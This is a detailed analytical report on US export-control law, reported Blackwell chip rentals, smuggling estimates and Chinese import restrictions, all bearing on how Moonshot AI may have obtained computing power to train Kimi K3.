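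For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must show that the accused acted willfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. It can fine a company for exporting without a licence without proving intent, but it must prove knowledge under General Prohibition Ten. Knowledge includes deliberately avoiding the facts.

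The table applies these rules to four ways Moonshot could have obtained computing power for K3. Each case is assumed to have taken place entirely before July 16, 2026.

| What Moonshot did | Seller or provider | Moonshot | What a prosecutor would need to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought Blackwell servers in Thailand | Broke the headquarters rule if it had no licence | Liable if it knowingly took part | The real buyer was Moonshot or its subsidiary, there was no licence, and the accused knew the sale was illegal |
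| Rented Blackwell servers in Thailand | Probably broke no rule | Probably broke no rule | The rental was a disguised sale, or the provider had obtained the chips illegally and the accused knew |
| Rented Blackwell servers inside China | Whoever sent the chips to China without a licence broke the rules; the Chinese owner did too if it knew | Possibly liable for using the chips | The chips entered China without a licence, and Moonshot knew or avoided finding out |
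| Rented Hopper chips from Alibaba | Broke no rule if Alibaba had obtained the chips legally | Broke no rule in that case | Which chips Alibaba supplied, how and when it obtained them, and whether it broke the terms of a licence |

If the servers were bought in Thailand, the case would probably depend on who bought them. If Moonshot bought them in its own name, the seller could hardly deny knowing the buyer was Chinese. If Moonshot used a Thai front company, the seller might be innocent, and the case would focus on Moonshot and the people who ran the front. Prosecutors would look for messages about who was paying and who would control the servers. The confusion before May 31 could help a defendant against a criminal charge, because a person who honestly thought the rule had lapsed did not act willfully. It would be a much weaker defence against a civil fine.

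A contract to rent servers in Thailand can amount to a purchase. If Moonshot paid the full price of the servers in advance, had the exclusive right to use them for their whole working life, and could order the data centre to move them, investigators could reasonably argue that it had bought them. An ordinary six-month lease from a company with many customers would be very hard to challenge under the rules of the time.

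**Renting Blackwell servers inside China.** The main violation would have happened when somebody brought the servers into the country, before Moonshot became a customer. BIS is not known to have licensed any Blackwell sales to China, so an AI company there would have had good reason to suspect that the servers were illegal. But Moonshot could argue that it had bought computing time as an ordinary cloud customer and had not "used" the chips as the regulations mean the word. No well-known court case has tested General Prohibition Ten against a cloud customer. The case against the supplier would be stronger than the case against Moonshot.

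**Renting Hopper chips from Alibaba.** The export rules differed widely between Hopper models. Alibaba could have bought H800s freely in early 2023, H20s freely until April 2025, and H200s with a licence in 2026. But the H100 has been export-controlled since the 2022 rules, so any H100s in a Chinese data centre would need explaining. Renting out legally acquired chips was generally allowed, even inside China. Handing over the servers could have required a new licence, because the regulations also cover transfers within China.

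A conviction would be difficult in any of these cases if the people and records were in China. But the US government can act against a foreign company without proving in court that it broke a rule, for example by putting it on the Entity List.

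## The reported Blackwell servers inside China

Renting Blackwell chips inside China is legally riskier than renting them in Thailand, because someone probably had to smuggle them in. The Information reported in late July 2026 that Moonshot had rented Blackwell chips inside China for Kimi K3. In November, Bloomberg described documents about another batch of Blackwell servers, in the Chinese city of Qingyang. The documents contain names, dates and prices, but they concern a deal from August, after K3 came out.

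### What The Information reported

The Information published its article within a week of Michael Kratsios's post on X. Three people with knowledge of the matter told it that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Two of them said the company was looking for more Blackwells for later models such as Kimi K4, which is supposed to be significantly larger than K3. Chen (2026) summarised those plans on July 29 in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*.

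The Information's report is the most direct public evidence that Blackwell chips helped to train K3. Its sources named K3, which Kratsios had not done when he wrote about chips. But the sources are anonymous, and "including" is vague. It could mean a few dozen Blackwells among thousands of older chips, or almost nothing but Blackwells. Moonshot might also have used the Blackwells for only one stage of training, such as reinforcement learning.

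The Information also reported, according to a July 29 article in Tom's Hardware, that Moonshot used Blackwell chips in the data centres of two Chinese firms. Neither firm reportedly had enough of them to train K3, so Moonshot had to work out how to connect eight-chip servers in separate data centres. The Information also quoted a researcher at a large Chinese technology company, who said training frontier models on Chinese chips was difficult or impossible. The researcher said those chips were a generation or two behind Nvidia's and buyers had to wait several months for them.

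Tom's Hardware added its own conclusions. It wrote in its headline that Moonshot "circumvented" both American export controls and Chinese import controls. But if Moonshot was a customer of the two firms, they or their suppliers had got the chips past those controls, perhaps long before Moonshot signed a contract. Tom's Hardware also called it an "open secret" that many leading Chinese companies own or can use Blackwells, and mentioned a theory that Beijing deliberately ignores this, but named no source for either statement.

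Even the location of the chips is partly an inference. Tom's Hardware wrote that the two firms had Blackwells despite both US and Chinese restrictions. This implies that the data centres are in China, since Chinese import controls do not apply to a server in, say, Malaysia. But the article does not name the firms or say where their data centres are, and some Chinese companies operate data centres abroad.

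The use of eight-chip servers is slight evidence that they are in China. A smuggler can pack such a server in a crate and send it as ordinary freight. A 72-chip GB300 rack weighs well over a tonne and needs liquid cooling, so it is harder to move discreetly and to install in an older building. Smuggling servers a few crates at a time would also tend to leave each Chinese owner with a small cluster, which fits the report that neither firm had enough.

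### The Qingyang documents

Bloomberg's report of November 10, 2026, is based on financing documents for 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips. According to the documents, Moonshot had agreed to rent the servers, which are in Qingyang, a city and national computing hub in western China. Each server has eight chips, for a total of 256 B300s.

According to Stan's summary of Bloomberg's findings, the servers belong to Lingmeixin (Beijing) Technology, whose website describes it as a distributor of DJI drones. Lingmeixin bought them from a company that mainly sells alcohol, including the Chinese spirit Maotai, and had recently moved into AI. Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) describes the seller as a subsidiary of an online liquor retailer. The documents do not show how the seller got the servers.

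Lingmeixin paid for the servers with the help of a 200 million yuan ($30 million) loan from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank. The bank and Lingmeixin signed two contracts on August 4, according to the Thai news site Bangkokbiznews (2026). Lingmeixin pledged the servers as security, along with its rental contract with Moonshot, worth 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). If Lingmeixin stopped repaying the loan, the bank could try to claim both the machines and Moonshot's payments. Moonshot is a well-known AI company and its payments came to more than twice the loan, which would have made lending to a drone distributor much safer for the bank.

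The rental comes to 13.5 million yuan, or about $2 million, per server. Bloomberg estimated that this was roughly 350% more than the going rate in the United States. Neither Stan nor Bangkokbiznews gives the length of the lease, which makes a large difference to the price per hour:

$2.025 million ÷ (8 chips × 8,760 hours) ≈ $29 per chip per hour over one year

Over five years, the same payment comes to less than $6 an hour.

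The loan works out to about $940,000 for each of the 32 servers. If Lingmeixin spent the whole loan on them, it paid at least that much per server, around twice the price implied by Bloomberg's comparison with the American market.

Moonshot disputes the documents. It said it had no business relationship with Lingmeixin and did not take part in or approve the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment on November 3, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records in a Chinese government database. Nvidia and Super Micro said they did no business with the companies involved. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a US export licence.

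The removal of the name looks suspicious, but it could have an innocent explanation. Lingmeixin might have claimed a famous customer to get its loan, then corrected the record when journalists started asking. Moonshot might also have rented the servers through another company, and so could truthfully deny a relationship with Lingmeixin. Or the original documents might have been accurate, and somebody wanted to hide the deal. Public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

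The evidence that the servers exist is somewhat better, because a bank accepted them as security. Chinese documents that list Nvidia chips don't always show that anyone has them. According to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, Bloomberg found investment approvals, tenders and company filings in July 2025 that listed more than 115,000 Nvidia chips for about 30 planned data centres, mostly in the western deserts, but no evidence that the developers had obtained them. Unlike those plans, the Qingyang documents describe the financing of a purchase.

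Even if the documents are accurate, the deal cannot show how Moonshot trained K3. Lingmeixin and the bank signed their contracts 19 days after Moonshot released the model, and no report suggests that Moonshot used these servers earlier. The 256 B300s are also too few for a large training run. At 40% of their top speed, they would take about five months to repeat the training of K2, a much smaller model. They would be more useful for running K3. They could form four of the 64-chip groups that Moonshot recommends, and the company was short of capacity for its users that summer.

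The case suggests that by August 2026 a company with no obvious connection to AI could buy hundreds of B300s inside China, and that a Chinese bank would help pay for them.

### How the servers reach China

Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises The Information's December 2025 account of how Blackwell chips reached DeepSeek, Moonshot's rival. In that account, the chips first went into data centres in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them, and companies that develop server equipment inspected the installations. People then took the servers apart and shipped them to China, where DeepSeek used the chips to develop a new model.

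This method works because an inspection shows only where a server is that day. The buyer can pass the manufacturer's check with a real data centre, then move the servers out the next week if nobody comes back. The account came from unnamed sources, and Bloomberg's summary does not identify the countries.

In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells. The official said the chips were probably in a cluster at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, as Deccan Herald reported. The US government also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. The official would not say how the government knew this and did not explain how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

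The official's statement supports The Information's report, but the two may not be independent. Officials and the journalists could have talked to the same people, or the journalists could have talked to the officials. The accusation resembles the one against Moonshot five months later. In both cases the administration said a Chinese laboratory had used Blackwells and distilled American models, but published no evidence.

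US court cases contain more detail. The largest is the Super Micro case, which concerns about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The indictment alleges that the buyer could not have stored or used so many, and that brokers working with the defendants sent most of them to China. It puts a value on only some of these shipments, $510 million worth of servers that allegedly reached China in April and May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In April 2026, Epoch AI noted that most such allegations were still unproven in court. Martindale's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating Supermicro smuggling scandal* (July 2026) reported that the affair now also involved someone at Nvidia.

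Power demand is another way to check the allegation. Grunewald calculated that $2.5 billion worth of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. Thailand, where the reported buyer OBON is based, has only a few hundred megawatts in total. If the servers had stayed there, they would have taken up a large share of that capacity, and somebody would probably have noticed. The calculation does not show where they went instead.

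Smugglers also have ways to fool inspectors after the servers have gone, such as the dummy servers that one defendant in the Super Micro case allegedly set up. *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, describes an earlier method that The Information uncovered. When smugglers learned of an inspection, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines, so an inspector with a list of serial numbers would find every number on it. The testimony also cites reports that Blackwells were reaching China by early 2025, months after Nvidia began to ship them in quantity.

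Missing servers can be hard to interpret, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them, according to Grunewald. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

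Megaspeed had bought the chips and Alibaba was a customer, but those facts alone did not show whether Alibaba was renting the chips in Malaysia, which was generally legal, or had received them in China.

Some of the trade is much smaller. Kondi (2026) searched trade and procurement records for *Covert Compute*, a study for the research organisation C4ADS, and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as part of larger contracts. Kondi counted only chips named openly in the records, so the real numbers are almost certainly higher. Trade on this scale could supply a university laboratory, but K3 would have needed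 a far larger source.

### The market inside China

According to Epoch AI, the owner of a server in China can sell it fairly openly, because Chinese law does not forbid reselling export-controlled chips. But Beijing has reasons to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips, and Chinese customs officers have stopped some imports.

*Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a Financial Times investigation from July 2025, found that distributors in the provinces of Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui had sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in three months. The journalists saw sales contracts and spoke to people who knew about the transactions. The B200, an earlier Blackwell chip than the B300, was the most sought-after model and was widely available. One distributor, Gate of the Era, reportedly made about $400 million of the sales.

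Buyers pay a premium for the risk and the middlemen. Epoch AI puts typical resale prices at one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges. In one Hopper-era deal, about 2,000 chips that would normally cost roughly $50 million sold for $103 million. In another, a broker arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese electrical appliance maker, or $50,000 per chip. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment.

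If Lingmeixin paid a little over $940,000 per server, its purchase price was near the top of Epoch AI's usual range. The rent was much higher than that, but a company renting out servers in this market has to cover more than the hardware. It cannot count on repairs or spare parts from the manufacturer, and it might lose the servers if the authorities took action. A customer who badly needs chips may also accept a high price.

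Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported B300s at one of China's largest telecommunications companies, a much bigger organisation than Lingmeixin. The two firms that reportedly supplied Moonshot could therefore be almost any kind of business, from a state-owned operator to a small investor with a few dozen servers.

### Estimates of the volume

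Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers combine known cases with guesses about cases they have missed. Many measure the total in H100-equivalents to account for differences in chip speed. A B200, for example, counts as a little more than two H100s.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, published the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China in April 2026. Using two methods, it estimated that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of the country's total AI computing power. Its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

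The first estimate starts with chips that disappeared from legal supply chains. Indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may not have gone to China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its middle assumption was that a quarter of smuggled chips are detected, based partly on similar detection rates that researchers have found for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result was the equivalent of about 530,000 H100s.

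For the other method, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The result was about 700,000. When Epoch AI combined the two methods, it gave more weight to the first because indictments often include specific quantities.

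The detection rate is the weakest number in the calculation. Epoch AI allowed it to vary between 10% and 80%, so the known cases could be anything from a small fraction of the trade to most of it. The total also depends heavily on the two largest cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for about 250,000 of the H100-equivalents in the allegations. No court has yet found that either set of chips went to China.

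Other researchers have produced similar figures with similar methods. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the number for 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, used their work to calculate a total through 2025. Epoch AI's dealer method also follows the CNAS study, so the three estimates support each other less than independent ones would.

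SemiAnalysis, a company that sells data on the chip industry, has published the highest recent figure. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, excluding models that Nvidia designed for China, such as the H20. They compared how many chips factories produced with where the chips ended up.

| Source | Period | Smuggled into China | 90% range |
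|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | Through November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts of chips | |

A gigawatt measures electrical power, so the number of chips depends on which ones they are. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted the SemiAnalysis figure to "up to 1.5 million" chips, which assumes one kilowatt per chip. That is low for a complete server. An eight-chip B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts:

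1,500,000 kilowatts ÷ 14 kilowatts × 8 chips ≈ 860,000 chips

If the servers were H100 servers, which draw about 10 kilowatts each, the answer would be about 1.2 million. The SemiAnalysis figure also covers most of 2026, when the trade seems to have grown, so it could be consistent with Epoch AI's.

SemiAnalysis has since published some of its supporting evidence. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) compares customs records and finds that China reports 75 times more imports of Taiwanese servers than Taiwan reports sending there. Much of this gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records the country it was shipped to, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures for this trade. The gap therefore shows that many servers reach China indirectly, which is legal for ordinary servers.

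Servers that went from Malaysia and Indonesia to China cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers, so Nanos and colleagues concluded that many must contain AI chips. They put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 licensed H200s arrived in China that year, so some expensive servers could have entered legally. But at eight chips per server, those H200s would fill only 5,000 servers, worth perhaps $2 billion.

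*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, examines one route, through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference could be servers whose owners told Malaysian customs they were going elsewhere. It could also include errors and differences in how the two countries classify goods, so Juniewicz describes the data only as "consistent with" smuggling.

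The Information has reported an even larger operation, citing two people who know Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed. They said she had helped arrange shipments that brought about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Grunewald noted that it is unclear how many of these were among Megaspeed's own purchases, so adding them to the 50,000 that Nvidia at first could not find could count some chips twice.

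The estimates vary widely, but even the lower ones are consistent with what The Information reported about K3. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 280,000 chips into China in 2025 and that around half were Blackwells. Two Chinese firms could have owned several thousand of those roughly 140,000 Blackwells without attracting much attention. These totals don't show whether Moonshot used any of them, and the public evidence that it did is still the account given by The Information's sources.

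## China's own restrictions on Nvidia chips

A Blackwell server smuggled past US export controls still has to get through Chinese customs. Since mid-2025, Beijing has discouraged, delayed or blocked purchases of several Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let the company sell. The known facts about these Chinese controls give little support to Tom's Hardware's conclusion that Moonshot circumvented them as well as the American ones. Most of the Chinese controls concern chips weaker than the B300, and none appears to stop an AI company from renting computing time.

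### Why Beijing limits chips that its companies want

One of Chinese officials' two main concerns is security, according to an August 2025 Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). They worry that Nvidia's chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denies this. But US officials were considering location tracking to catch smugglers, and two members of Congress had introduced a bill to require anti-smuggling mechanisms in advanced chips (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*).

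Beijing's other concern is industrial policy. It wants Huawei and smaller Chinese chip designers to replace Nvidia, and they need customers to do that. Developers are used to Nvidia's software and have been reluctant to switch, according to *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today. Nvidia said its share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% in 2022 to zero, a figure that cannot include smuggled chips.

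National pride may also have played a part. In July 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the US wanted China to keep using its fourth-best AI chip. Chinese regulators found such remarks "insulting" and pushed companies harder to buy domestic chips, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*.

The policy is expensive for Chinese AI companies. Biden administration officials once estimated that losing the H20 would make running inference on advanced models three to six times more expensive for them.

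### The quality and supply of Chinese-made chips

The anonymous researcher whom The Information quoted on frontier training in July 2026 said that Chinese chips were a generation or two behind Nvidia's and that buyers waited several months for them. This is one person's account, but other reports also describe shortages. US sanctions on manufacturing equipment have limited advanced production at SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker. Chinese companies were also short of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to fetch data quickly, according to Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report*.

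Senior officials in Beijing were more positive, and by October 2025 had decided that domestic chips performed about as well as the ones Nvidia made for China, according to the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*. The officials and the researcher could both be right. A B300 does about fifteen times as many operations per second as an H20, so a Chinese chip could match the H20 and still be a poor substitute for a B300.

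China planned to triple its production of advanced chips in 2026. If the researcher was right about the waiting times that July, production had still not caught up with demand.

### The measures since July 2025

None of the measures below appears to be a published law or regulation. A Chinese agency announced the first, and the rest are known only from press reports. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency.

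| Date | Measure | Issued by | Form | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Summons over security risks in the H20 | CAC | Published administrative action | Nvidia |
| July–August 2025 | Pressure not to buy the H20 | CAC and other agencies | Unpublished guidance | Technology companies and other firms |
| September 2025 | Instruction to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D | CAC | Unpublished order | Large technology companies |
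| October 2025 | Stricter checks on chip shipments | Customs, with the CAC | Enforcement campaign | Importers |
| November 2025 | Only Chinese AI chips in new state-funded data centres | Unknown | Unpublished guidance | Data centre projects |
| January 2026 | Block on the H200 | Customs and other officials | Unpublished instructions | Customs agents and technology companies |
| May 2026 | Import ban on the RTX 5090D V2 | Customs | Unpublished list | Importers |
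| August 2026 | Case-by-case approval of H200 orders | NDRC | Administrative approval | Buyers |

The CAC summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the US agreed to let the company resume H20 sales. It demanded that Nvidia explain possible "backdoors", hidden means of controlling a chip, and cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It did not ban the H20. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

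By then the CAC had already given companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba "window guidance" to stop ordering H20s, according to Notebookcheck. Window guidance is an informal instruction from a regulator that companies usually follow, though the law doesn't require it. In August, Bloomberg reported that a range of firms had received letters discouraging H20 purchases, most strongly for government and national security work. Some letters included questions about why the companies needed the H20 when Chinese chips were available. Bloomberg's sources said the letters were not an outright ban.

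News outlets disagree about which Nvidia chips the September order covered. Bloomberg Law's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) says the CAC told companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip, and cancel their orders for it. Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025) says the country's biggest technology companies were banned from buying Nvidia's AI chips, and the Financial Times wrote that the order covered all Nvidia products. If the broader accounts are right, the order also covered the B300.

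The customs campaign followed within weeks. Officers at major ports first looked for H20s and RTX Pro 6000Ds, then extended their checks to all advanced chips, partly to catch those exported from other countries in violation of US controls. Customs had previously done little to stop chip imports if the importer paid the duties. Some officials also examined old shipments for false declarations. Deccan Chronicle's *China Steps Up Customs Crackdown on Nvidia AI Chips* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

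In November 2025, Reuters reported, citing two anonymous sources, that government guidance allowed new data centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Most Chinese data centres have received some state funding, so the guidance could affect a large part of the industry. But the sources did not say which agency had issued it, and it was unclear whether it applied nationwide. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, records only that the government "reportedly" gave the order.

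Beijing changed its position on the H200 several times in 2026. In January, just as the US began to consider export licences for the chip, Chinese customs officials told agents it could not enter China. One person briefed on the instruction called it "basically a ban for now", according to Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia’s H200 imports, sources say* (2026). MyInd's *China blocks Nvidia’s H200 AI chips at customs* (2026) reported that officials also told technology companies not to buy H200s unless absolutely necessary.

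Later that month, China reportedly approved purchases of about 400,000 H200s by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The conditions were so restrictive that the companies had not placed orders, according to a source cited in HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit*. MLex (2026) reported that by May 21 the US had cleared more than ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Beijing had still not formally approved the imports.

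Customs also put the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that some AI developers used, on a list of banned goods that month. Tom's Hardware reports in *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* that the Financial Times saw a document confirming this. The card belongs to the Blackwell generation but is far weaker than a B300. Peddie notes in *Second best not good enough, says China* that the ban applied only to that model.

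In August 2026, ByteDance and Tencent finally received about 10,000 H200s each, a tenth of what the US had cleared each of them to buy. The NDRC still had to approve every server order, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules*. Business Standard (2026) reported that Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers.

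Accounts differ on where the first chips went. Asia Business Daily's *China Allows Import of Nvidia H200 Chips to Mainland* reported that some could enter the mainland. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* said that Beijing wanted them in Hong Kong, which has its own customs system.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips to China in the quarter it reported on November 17, but then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

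### Whether the H20 was unrestricted

Tom's Hardware wrote that neither US nor Chinese trade law blocked the H20. For US law, this is true only in the sense that Nvidia could sell the chip to China with a licence.

No published Chinese law appears to have banned the H20, but the CAC had told large companies to stop ordering it, and customs officers had looked for it at the ports. These measures could stop a purchase as effectively as a law.

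China's restrictions did not make Moonshot's H20s suspicious, because the CAC's guidance concerned new purchases, and Moonshot or a cloud company could have acquired the chips before the CAC issued it. NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the guidance.

### Whether Moonshot got round Chinese import controls

Tom's Hardware drew its conclusion from The Information's article. The opening of that article cites US rules that should keep advanced Nvidia chips from Chinese firms, but does not mention Chinese import rules.

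No published Chinese rule appears to ban the B300 or GB300 by name. Beijing had little need for such a ban because Washington already barred the chips' sale to China. An August 2026 Business Standard explainer on which Nvidia chips could enter China cited only US controls as the reason Chinese customers could not buy more advanced ones. Chinese law does not require importers to obey US export rules, so a shipment can violate those rules and still be an ordinary import in China. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) reports the same attitude among traders and describes what Americans call a black market as "just a market" in China.

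Three of the broader measures could still cover Blackwell servers inside China:

- **The customs checks apply to importers.** An importer that declared B300 servers as something else would have broken Chinese law. One that declared them correctly and paid the duty before the checks began might not have. Some Blackwells certainly arrived early enough, since distributors were openly selling B200s by mid-2025.
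- **The data centre guidance applies to the owner or developer.** It would matter if the two Chinese firms that reportedly supplied Moonshot had used state money for new data centres. Nobody has publicly identified them.
- **The September order applies to the companies that received it.** ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly did. No report says that Moonshot did, and the order concerned buying and testing chips.

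None of these measures is known to cover a company that rents computing time in someone else's data centre. If Moonshot was only a customer, the facts suggest at most that its suppliers, or whoever sold them the servers, may have evaded Chinese controls. If Moonshot imported the GB300 servers that Kratsios said it had acquired, it would have had to deal with customs itself, but he did not say where those servers were.

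Chinese import controls do not apply to the chips in Thailand. Renting them would also have fit Beijing's H200 policy, which let large companies use foreign chips as long as most of the chips stayed outside the mainland.

No Chinese authority has publicly accused Moonshot of breaking an import rule. The embassy and the Commerce Ministry directed their public responses at Washington. Regulators issue most of their instructions on chips privately and could have warned Moonshot the same way, so the lack of a public accusation does not prove that they approved of what the company did.

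### Why Beijing has not visibly acted

The simplest explanation is that Moonshot broke no Chinese rule, but that would not explain why sellers can still offer Blackwell servers in China more than a year after customs began looking for smuggled chips.

Tom's Hardware mentioned a theory that Beijing deliberately ignores the trade so that companies like Moonshot can catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND think tank, gave a related explanation for the H20 guidance in August 2025. He thought Beijing was using uncertainty to create enough demand for Huawei's chips while still letting companies buy the H20s they really needed. Procurement records of Chinese state institutions also list orders for products under the US export ban, according to *Hatszoros áron árulják az Nvidia chipjeit Kínában* (2026), published by the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu.

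However, no official or document has confirmed a policy of tolerating Blackwells, and such a policy does not fit with Beijing's months of blocking the H200, which Chinese AI companies could buy legally and in much larger numbers. A government whose main aim was to help those companies keep up would hardly have done that. Officials may have seen smuggled Blackwells as less of a threat to Huawei because they were scarce and expensive, but there is no direct evidence of that.

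Another possibility is that Beijing cannot fully control the grey market. In November 2026, sellers in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics district, were asking $3 million to $3.4 million for an eight-chip B300 server, five to six times the US price. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that buyers could find one by asking the right person. A seller named Wu said the hardware came through Hong Kong.

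Black-market prices also suggest that enforcement has had some effect. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026) reported that a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China at the end of 2025 and more than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) by June. Servers with A100s, a chip from 2020, tripled in price to as much as $82,000. James's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026) linked the increases to a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze. *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), on the Chinese portal ifeng (凤凰网), attributed them mainly to US action against indirect supply routes. Strong demand would also have raised prices, so the increases do not show how strictly Chinese customs was enforcing the restrictions.

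At November's prices, the Shenzhen market could hardly have supplied a large training run. Four thousand B300s, or 500 servers, would cost at least $1.5 billion, three-quarters of the $2 billion that Moonshot raised in May. A company buying that many would need a cheaper supplier, and customs would be less likely to miss such a large shipment than a small one.

Beijing may also exempt companies that can show they need Nvidia chips. This explanation has the best evidence, but only for the H200. Officials told companies in January to buy the chip only if necessary, and the NDRC later approved orders one at a time. Wccftech listed DeepSeek with ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent as companies due to get H200s, so a specialised AI laboratory could apparently qualify. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reported that Beijing was considering a quota of domestic chips for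 every H200 order, which would help both Huawei and the AI companies.

If Chinese chips are as unsuitable for frontier training as the researcher cited by The Information said, Moonshot would have had a good case for an exemption. But no report says that it applied for one, or that Beijing has exempted anyone's Blackwells. The reported H200 deliveries came too late to help train K3.

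## How much computing Kimi K3 needed, and which chips could have supplied it

On July 30, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba supplied Moonshot with about 20,000 Nvidia chips. This is the only source of computing from before K3's release whose size has been reported. If the chips were H200s, as Bloomberg's sources said, they could have done the main training run in about a month without any Blackwells.

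### The Alibaba cluster

Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors, expects the companies it backs to use its cloud, and it has a computing agreement with Moonshot. Several people told Bloomberg that the agreement was specifically for H200s, according to The Next Web. Alibaba denied providing H200s, but it did not deny the 20,000-chip arrangement and would not say which chips it had supplied.

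News outlets also differ on what Moonshot did with the chips. The Next Web wrote that Moonshot trained K3 on them. Reuters, summarising the same Bloomberg report, wrote only that the cluster accounts for a key portion of the computing power behind Moonshot's Kimi models, which could include running older models for users. Reuters' account doesn't make clear how many of the 20,000 chips Moonshot used for K3, or for how long.

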